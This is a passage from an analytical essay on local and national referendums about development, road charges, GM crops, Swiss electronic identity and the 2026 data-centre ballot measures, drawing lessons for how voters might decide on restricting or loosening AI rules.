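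Since 2000, voters in Davis, a university city near Sacramento, have had to approve any rezoning of farmland or open space. They rejected five of the seven projects put to them between 2005 and 2022. One of the two they approved was a revised version of a project they had narrowly rejected. The first version, in 2016, combined housing with offices and laboratories, and residents worried about traffic on an already crowded road. Two years later, the developers proposed only student housing, routed cars through the university campus instead of that road, and added several hundred beds at reduced rents. About 60% of voters approved the new version.

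Concessions did not win approval for a proposed business park on the edge of the city. Voters rejected it by about four percentage points in 2020, and by 28 points in 2022 after the developers had cut the site roughly in half. Opponents of the student housing had objected to particular features that the developers could change, whereas many opponents of the business park seem to have wanted no business park there. A company that offered a smaller version of superintelligence would face the same problem with people who fear any version.

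Results elsewhere in California have varied from year to year. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters decide growth issues* (2004) reported that voters in Ojai approved rental housing for older people, while those in Redwood City rejected a high-rise housing project. Planetizen's *California Voters Like Jobs But Not Housing* (2012) reported that opponents of growth won most of about a dozen local votes that year, and that most of the projects that succeeded promised jobs.

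Gerber and Phillips also studied whether cities change their urban growth boundaries, lines beyond which they severely restrict building. For *Evaluating the Effects of Direct Democracy on Public Policy* (2005), they surveyed planning officials in 290 Californian cities, of which 85 had a boundary. They knew how 80 of these cities had adopted theirs:

| | Adopted by citizens' initiative | Adopted by councils and other public bodies |
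|---|---|---|
| Number of cities | 15 | 65 |
| Voters must approve any alteration | 100% | 15% |
| Boundary enclosed more than 25 years' supply of land for building | 0% | 25% |
| Boundary altered since adoption | 0% | 27% |

Most of the changes loosened the restriction, with 19% of the 65 cities expanding their boundary and 8% contracting it. If the 15 cities with voter-made boundaries had been as likely to expand theirs, the chance of none doing so would have been about 4% (0.81¹⁵). The comparison doesn't adjust for how long each boundary had existed, and more than half of the boundaries dated from 1990 or later. Some of the 15 cities may have had no reason to expand yet.

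These results are compatible with the finding that developers can usually build. A developer can offer something to the neighbours of a particular project, but may gain too little from moving a whole city's boundary to justify paying for a campaign. Similarly, voters could approve individual AI systems while the general limit stayed where it was.

The 15 initiatives also produced stricter boundaries, though not because the residents of those cities were more opposed to growth. Gerber and Phillips found that residents were more likely to use an initiative where the council favoured growth. People who would have preferred a moderate limit had to choose between no limit and a strict one that only another vote could loosen. In the same way, voters who can't get moderate AI rules from Congress might support a ban, and then find it hard to replace the ban with the rules they wanted.

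Bargaining also takes money, and some developers would rather build elsewhere. Legal Planet's *The ballot-box and urban infill* (2014) argues that even the threat of a vote raises the cost of a controversial project, because the developer has to budget for a long political campaign. In 2016, voters in Costa Mesa, south of Los Angeles, started requiring a vote on many larger projects, including those that added 40 or more homes. *Laguna Beach ballot measure could require public vote on larger projects* (Bartholomew, 2022) reports that by March 2022 developers had proposed only one larger project, which the council had approved but not scheduled for a vote.

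The state had meanwhile told Costa Mesa to make room in its zoning for 11,760 more homes by 2029. In November 2022, the council asked voters to loosen the voter-approval requirement, and they agreed. In 2020, voters in the city of Alameda, near San Francisco, refused to repeal the city's 1973 limits on apartment buildings. The state declared the following year that the limits broke its housing law, and the city set them aside. Congress could override a single state's popular-mandate requirement for AI in the same way.

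Davis voters have kept their requirement, which expires every ten years unless they renew it. They adopted it by a narrow majority, then renewed it with about three quarters of the vote in 2010 and more than four fifths in 2020, so supporters of growth lost by more each time they had a chance to end it. Residents had little reason to give up the power to reject or improve each project. In 2023, according to CP&DR, the city council declined to schedule votes on four projects because it wanted to concentrate on raising revenue. One of the developers then turned to a state rule that lets builders bypass local zoning in cities without an approved housing plan.

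People who might have moved to a city if it had built more homes can't vote there. Between 1990 and 2000, house prices rose by as much as 14% more in Californian cities with growth boundaries than in those without them, according to the Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy's *Growth Management Policy in California* (2004), though the boundaries may not have caused all of the difference. A bargain between developers and existing residents can easily leave out everyone else, just as an AI company could offer American voters a share of its profits and offer nothing to people abroad who face the same risks.

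London has a more generous form of this bargain. Since 2018, social housing landlords who want city funding to demolish and rebuild an estate have generally had to win a ballot of its residents first. Residents have approved nearly all of these schemes, which usually guarantee existing tenants a new home on the estate. Landlords know before the vote which residents they need to satisfy and can offer each of them something valuable, whereas no AI company could make such a specific promise to a whole country.

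### Two Swiss votes on technology

Swiss voters rejected an electronic identity law in 2021 and approved a revised one four and a half years later. Under the first law, private companies would have issued the digital equivalent of an identity card, while the government checked people's details and supervised the companies. Opponents argued that companies should not control an official document and collected enough signatures to force a vote, in which 64% voted no.

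Three days later, all the groups in parliament called for a state-run electronic identity. Under the law that followed, the federal government would issue it for free, it would be optional, and users' data would be stored on their own phones. Opponents forced another vote in September 2025. This time 50.4% voted yes, a margin of about 21,000 out of 2.7 million votes.

Support had risen by about 15 points, from just under 36%. The revision removed the main objection from 2021, but experience with other digital services may also have changed some minds. Politicians needed to change only who issued the document and where people's data was kept, but even then they won by a small margin.

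The other technology was genetically modified crops. In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters, with a majority in every canton, approved an initiative for a five-year ban on farmers growing them. Parliament has since extended the ban five times, most recently until the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25 years instead of five. Scientists can still run field trials, and companies can import approved modified food if they label it.

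Parliament extended the ban in 2012, even though a government-funded national research programme reported that year that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the modified crops themselves. The programme, which included about 30 projects on the benefits and risks of modified plants, also concluded that Swiss farmers would earn little from growing them. Many farmers preferred to advertise their food as free of modified crops, so hardly anyone in Swiss agriculture had a strong reason to demand change.

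The Swiss case suggests that even the scientific consensus required by the Statement on Superintelligence might not win a vote unless some people expected to benefit. AI has more powerful supporters than genetically modified maize ever had among Swiss farmers, and companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would publicise a favourable report. But they would have to persuade voters that the public would benefit too.

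Parliament's extensions also show that an expiry date does not guarantee that a ban will end. This one would have ended in 2010 if members had done nothing. Parliament has never had to ask voters whether they still wanted the ban, although opponents of an extension could have collected signatures to force a vote, so it is unclear whether the public or only its representatives wanted to keep it for so long. In 2025, the government proposed a separate law to permit some crops made with newer methods, provided that they contained no genes from other species and offered a clear benefit. The proposal partly resembles the bargain over electronic identity in offering a narrower permission with conditions attached.

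### Road charges in Stockholm and Edinburgh

Stockholm tried out a charge on driving into the city before its residents voted on it, while Edinburgh's residents voted on a charge they had never experienced. Both proposals added a restriction on drivers rather than removing one, but the votes are still relevant to whether a trial can change opinion.

Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January 3 to July 31, 2006. The city's mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no charge, but the national government pushed for the trial as part of an agreement with the Green Party. Before the trial, a little over a third of residents supported the idea. During it, traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, and drivers could see that the streets were emptier. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended. On September 17, 51.3% of the city's voters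 supported a permanent charge, 45.5% opposed it, and the rest cast blank votes. Several years later, support had risen to about 70%.

Edinburgh's council proposed charging drivers £2 a day to cross either of two rings around the city. In a postal vote in February 2005, 74% voted no on a turnout of 62%, and the council abandoned the plan.

Edinburgh's proposal also had less support than Stockholm's did before its trial. Excluding blank votes, 53% of Stockholm's voters supported the charge, roughly 17 points more than before the trial. The same gain in Edinburgh would have raised the yes vote from 26% to only 43%. An equally successful trial therefore probably would not have saved Edinburgh's proposal, unless residents had learned more from it than people in Stockholm did.

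The choice of electorate also helped in Stockholm. Fourteen surrounding municipalities held their own votes, in which about 60% opposed the charge. The national government reintroduced it in August 2007 anyway, and promised to spend the revenue on roads in the region. This concession to the suburban drivers who had voted no came only after they had lost.

Voters sometimes reject a congestion charge even after living with it. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced one in January 2013, and in September 2014 57% voted to abolish it. The vote was only advisory, and the city kept the charge because it needed the money for a railway tunnel and other projects. Offering compensation doesn't always persuade voters either. In December 2008, Greater Manchester proposed a charge together with nearly £3 billion of public transport improvements, most of which would be made before the charge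 began, and 79% voted no.

Stockholm's drivers could judge the congestion charge by looking at the traffic, and the city could end the trial by switching off its cameras. Few trials of advanced AI would be as easy to judge or stop.

### Vetoes, delays and bargains

The last column of the table is a judgement, since a single vote can have more than one effect.

| Field | Requirement | Result | Effect |
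|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss constitution | Majority of voters and of cantons | 176 of 242 proposals approved | Seldom a veto, because parliament can adjust proposals before the vote |
| Australian constitution | Majority of voters, and in four of six states | 8 of 45 approved | Close to a veto unless both major parties agree |
| Colorado state taxes | Popular vote on each increase | About a third approved, and no rise in general income or sales tax rates | Bargain on narrow taxes, veto on general ones |
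| Development in Californian cities | Popular vote on projects or rezoning | Development generally continued, with compensation for residents | Bargain, but a veto on some projects |
| Californian growth boundaries adopted by initiative | Popular vote on any alteration | None of 15 altered by 2003 | Veto in effect, or a delay that had not yet ended |
| Swiss electronic identity | Popular vote, if opponents collect enough signatures | 36% yes in 2021, 50.4% yes for a revised law in 2025 | Delay that ended in a bargain |
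| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland | Five-year ban adopted by popular vote, which parliament may extend | Five extensions, until the end of 2030 | Long delay, by parliament's choice |
| Stockholm road charge | Advisory vote after a seven-month trial | 51.3% yes | Short delay |
| Edinburgh road charge | Advisory vote without a trial | 26% yes | Veto |

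## Votes on AI and data centres, and what campaigns do to early majorities

American voters do not appear to have decided any ballot measure on the oversight of AI systems. In 2026, however, they voted on dozens of local measures about data centres and almost always chose to limit the centres.

On November 3, voters chose to limit data centre development in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Six earlier votes had gone the same way, bringing the total to 46 of 47, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley 2026). No state held a statewide vote on data centres, according to a lobbying firm's tally, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026). Campaigners in Ohio tried to put a ban in the state constitution, but they missed the signature deadline and now hope for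 a vote in November 2027.

The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) overstates these results. Only five of the 40 decisions in November were complete bans, and nine were non-binding. Twelve were partial bans, many of which cover only facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, and three were six-month pauses.

| Place and month | Question | Yes | No |
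|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, April | Require voter approval for large development incentives | 2,710 (66%) | 1,371 |
| Monterey Park, California, June | Ban data centres | 10,321 (88%) | 1,362 |
| Wrightstown, Wisconsin, August | Support public infrastructure for a large data centre (advisory) | 151 (13%) | 1,033 |
| Janesville, Wisconsin, November | Require voter approval for large projects on a former car factory site | 16,779 (63%) | 9,932 |
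| Harwood, North Dakota, November | Require stricter reviews of large developments | 105 (24%) | 325 |

Voters almost always chose to limit data centres, whether that required voting yes or no. By Montminy's count, a yes vote meant a limit in 28 of the November measures and support for data centres in the other 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. A habit of voting against change could explain the 13 rejections, but not the 27 approvals.

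The places that voted were not typical, though. Of the 38 measures that had qualified by September, 31 came from residents' petitions, so most of these places already had organised opponents. Officials can also avoid a vote. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners who thought a data centre ordinance was too weak forced a referendum on it, but the council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote. The mayor said the council could pass it again at its next meeting, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

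Only a few of the votes resembled a decision to loosen a restriction. Boulder City, Nevada, voted on whether to allow data centres on one area of land. Wilmington, Ohio, held four votes on rezoning land for them, and nearby Ashville voted on the terms for negotiating with a developer. Augusta Township in Michigan voted on another rezoning earlier in the year. The data centres lost all seven votes, but the evidence comes from four places, each with a dispute already under way.

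### Where the data centre was already going up

Harwood, a town of about 800 people, was the exception in November. Its voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there.

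The organisers needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce then campaigned against the measure, with the chamber matching every leaflet the organisers posted. A councillor warned that Applied Digital might try to take its site out of the city, which would then lose the company's taxes. Only 105 people voted for the measure, 14 more than had signed the petition. Michael Swartz, who led the effort, complained that the town's wording on the ballot would have made even him vote no.

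On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let their city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The centre was also under construction, and the vote was on its financing, not on whether to build it. Both towns stood to lose money by obstructing a project they already had. Massachusetts voters similarly demanded a say over new nuclear plants but refused to close the working ones.

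Coweta County, Georgia, which has a larger electorate, will vote on January 12 on whether to cancel the rezoning for a $17 billion campus and ban all other data centres, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026).

### Voters who reserved the decision for themselves

In at least three cities, voters created a popular-mandate requirement. Port Washington's covers tax incremental districts, which let a city pay some of a developer's costs out of the extra property tax the project will bring in. The city now needs voters' approval for any district with a starting value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million. Turnout was 50.9% of registered voters, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters pass referendum giving them a voice*. The new rule does not apply to the $15 billion campus for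 OpenAI and Oracle that prompted the petition, which was already under construction.

In Janesville, voters must approve any development of the old General Motors site that costs more than $450 million. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre there, but the city council let its agreement with the developer expire in June and imposed a 12-month moratorium on data centres in September, according to PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026). By November there was no proposal left to vote on. Grove City, Ohio, chose a broader rule, which according to Bonatesta covers any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or half a million gallons of water a day.

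None of these requirements seems to have produced a vote on a project yet. Business groups expect them mainly to deter investment. Schulz (2026) reports in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* that a Milwaukee chamber of commerce argued a required referendum adds uncertainty that can send investment elsewhere. The Janesville site has stood empty for two decades and needs $30 million of environmental cleanup, so it may stay empty with or without the rule. The chamber also sued over Port Washington's ordinance, but a judge upheld it in October, as Miston (2026) reports in *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*.

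Voters in Monterey Park banned data centres, and only another popular vote can lift the ban. The city council had already passed a ban but took it to the voters for that reason. Jose Sanchez, a councillor, also thought a popular vote would carry more weight in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). The developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign, and the Los Angeles Times' *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data* (2026) reports that the measure had no formal opposition. Supporters of the project had expected it to bring in $5 million to $7 million a year in tax, or roughly $80 to $120 for each of the city's 60,000 residents.

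One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless a public vote ends the ban sooner. It is unclear whether state law lets voters block data centres this way. KSHB's *Can Kansas voters block data centers* reports that the proposed ordinance in Emporia needed to pass a legal review as well as the vote.

The strictest proposal, for Massachusetts in 2028, would require a developer to get approval from two thirds of local voters, along with certificates on electricity and water, before it could get a permit for a data centre. Like the state's nuclear law, it sets conditions besides the vote, any of which could block a project that residents wanted.

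The requirements in Port Washington and Janesville passed with 66% and 63%, well below the 88% for Monterey Park's ban and the roughly 80% for bans in Trenton and Sunbury, Ohio. The Wisconsin requirements could also delay housing and factories, and business groups fought both measures, so the gap does not mean that people prefer a ban to having a say.

### Offers after the vote

The industry started offering concessions within weeks. A group whose members include several large developers published a pledge to pay for their own power, use less water and be more open with communities, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said he hoped companies could listen, adjust and work with communities to remove the bans. A pledge is easy to make, so a town would be wise to want it in a contract.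 Similarly, 87% of voters in the village of Perry, Ohio, approved a requirement that developers who want tax breaks back their promises of jobs and revenue with money.

Some opponents don't want a better offer. Joel Specht, who organised the measure in Conneaut, Ohio, said he was not interested in any development on usable farmland.

Some companies may also come to like the restrictions. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that limits on new building reduce competition for existing data centres, whose owners may be able to charge higher rents. State law often protects projects that already have their permits. AI companies could divide in the same way, since a ban on more powerful systems would protect whichever company had the best system when the ban took effect, and that company might not spend much on a campaign to lift it.

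### Power bills, water and noise

These votes are weak evidence of how people would vote on AI oversight. Ohioans told reporters they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WVXU also reports that data centres mostly do ordinary cloud computing, though AI is the main reason companies are building new ones. Residents of a town that bans data centres give up tax revenue and some jobs but can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere, whereas a national restriction on AI would also deny them AI products.

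Opinion on data centres has also formed recently. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who said the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. The director of the Marquette Law School Poll said in Urban Milwaukee's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026) that this was the largest shift on any issue in the poll's 14 years. He thought the main reason was that the parties had not yet taken fixed positions. If they do, the 2026 majorities could shrink.

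### The California initiatives

Californians came closer to a vote on AI itself. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, proposed an initiative to restrict chatbots for children. OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December, and in January the two organizations announced a joint version. They then reportedly turned to the legislature instead. Other Californians filed proposals that would have put OpenAI's corporate restructuring under closer state control.

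None of these seems to have reached the ballot. BTPM's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of November's 146 statewide measures, but the only AI-related votes it describes are the local ones on data centres.

Even so, OpenAI could afford to fight an initiative but chose, long before anyone had voted, to write one with a group that parents trust. The risk of losing was apparently enough to make it negotiate.

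### How Proposition 37 lost its lead

The data centre measures mostly kept their early majorities. Many ballot proposals do not, and the best-known recent example is another dispute over a new technology. In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on much of the genetically modified food sold in shops. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times polled voters twice during the campaign:

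| | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| September poll | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| October poll | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Result | 48.6% | 51.4% | |

Food and seed companies, led by Monsanto, spent about $46 million against the proposal, while its supporters spent about $9 million. Opponents argued that the rules were badly written, that the exemptions made no sense, and that labels could raise a family's grocery bill by up to $400 a year. They seldom disputed people's right to know what they were eating. The AI Policy Institute's respondents heard no arguments about their own household budgets.

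The 17-point drop between September and October came from people who had said yes, since there were as many undecided voters in October as in September. Undecided voters may explain the change between October and the vote. If everyone who had picked a side by October kept to it, about a third of the undecided voted yes and two thirds voted no.

A year later, support for a similar proposal in Washington state also fell, from 66% in a September poll to 49% of the vote, after opponents outspent supporters by nearly three to one.

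### Undecided voters and one-sided spending

Political scientists have long suspected that unsure voters vote no. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argued in *Demanding Choices* (1998) that this is a sensible way to handle a complicated proposal, since the existing rule is at least familiar. Alan Renwick compared polls with referendum results in several countries and found that support for change usually fell as the vote approached, with some clear exceptions.

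Early studies of campaign spending found that money spent against an initiative worked better than money spent for it. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), for example, found that business groups were good at blocking initiatives and poor at passing them. But supporters spend most when they expect to lose, so a simple comparison makes their money look useless. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser tried to correct for this in Californian initiatives from 1976 to 2004, and found that spending on either side had a strong effect. Thomas Stratmann had found in 2006 that supporters' television advertising on Californian measures from 2000 to 2004 worked at least as well as opponents'.

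California's Proposition 22 is evidence against relying on voters to keep a restriction. A 2019 state law would have made Uber, Lyft and similar companies treat their drivers as employees. In 2020 the companies asked voters for an exemption and spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents. A September poll by the University of California, Berkeley found 39% in favour, 36% against and 25% undecided. The proposal won 58.6% of the vote, so most of the undecided must have voted for it.

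Besides advertising, the companies had threatened to suspend their services in the state, which gave their users reason to fear losing service if the existing law stayed. They also offered drivers minimum earnings and help with health insurance. They wrote the measure so that the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths majority, which made the new rule harder to change than the old one.

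The side that spends more does not always win. In 2010, the Californian utility PG&E spent about $46 million supporting Proposition 16, while its opponents spent around $100,000. The measure would have made local governments win two thirds of the vote before they could start selling electricity in competition with companies like PG&E. PG&E wanted this popular-mandate requirement because it expected such votes to be hard to win. About 53% of voters rejected the measure.

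When the vote is on adopting an AI restriction, unsure voters and industry money both tend to work against it, as they did in Proposition 37. When the vote is on loosening one, unsure voters help to keep the restriction and industry money helps to remove it. The swings can be large compared with the majorities in the polls. If support for loosening began at 50%, a fall like the one in Proposition 37 would reduce it to 38%, and a rise like the one in Proposition 22 would bring it to about 70%, enough to pass even under a two-thirds rule. Neither figure is a forecast, and people who think a technology might kill them are probably harder to win over than people who want cheap taxi rides.

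### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry has begun to spend on politics at the scale a referendum would require. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to back candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Candidates spent up to $40 million on advertisements about data centres, according to BTPM. Elon Musk gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who support AI, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), but it is unclear how much of that had to do with AI.

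Technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1 in the local contests, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones. The group has an interest in reporting a high ratio, and the figure can't hold everywhere, since Monterey Park had no formal opposition. If it is even roughly right, the better-funded side lost almost every vote. Residents who know exactly where a data centre would be built may be harder to persuade than shoppers thinking about food labels.

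The effect on candidates is harder to judge. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45%. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and a professor interviewed for FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) warned against directly linking the results to data centres. In a national poll after the election, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. When Navigator Research asked voters in October to pick their top five issues from a list, only about a fifth included AI, so many respondents in the later poll were probably agreeing with what the question suggested.

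Much of Leading the Future's early advertising praised or attacked candidates over immigration or their loyalty to President Trump and did not mention AI, presumably because most voters want more regulation of AI and the fund's donors want less. In a referendum on loosening an AI rule, the industry would have to argue about AI itself.
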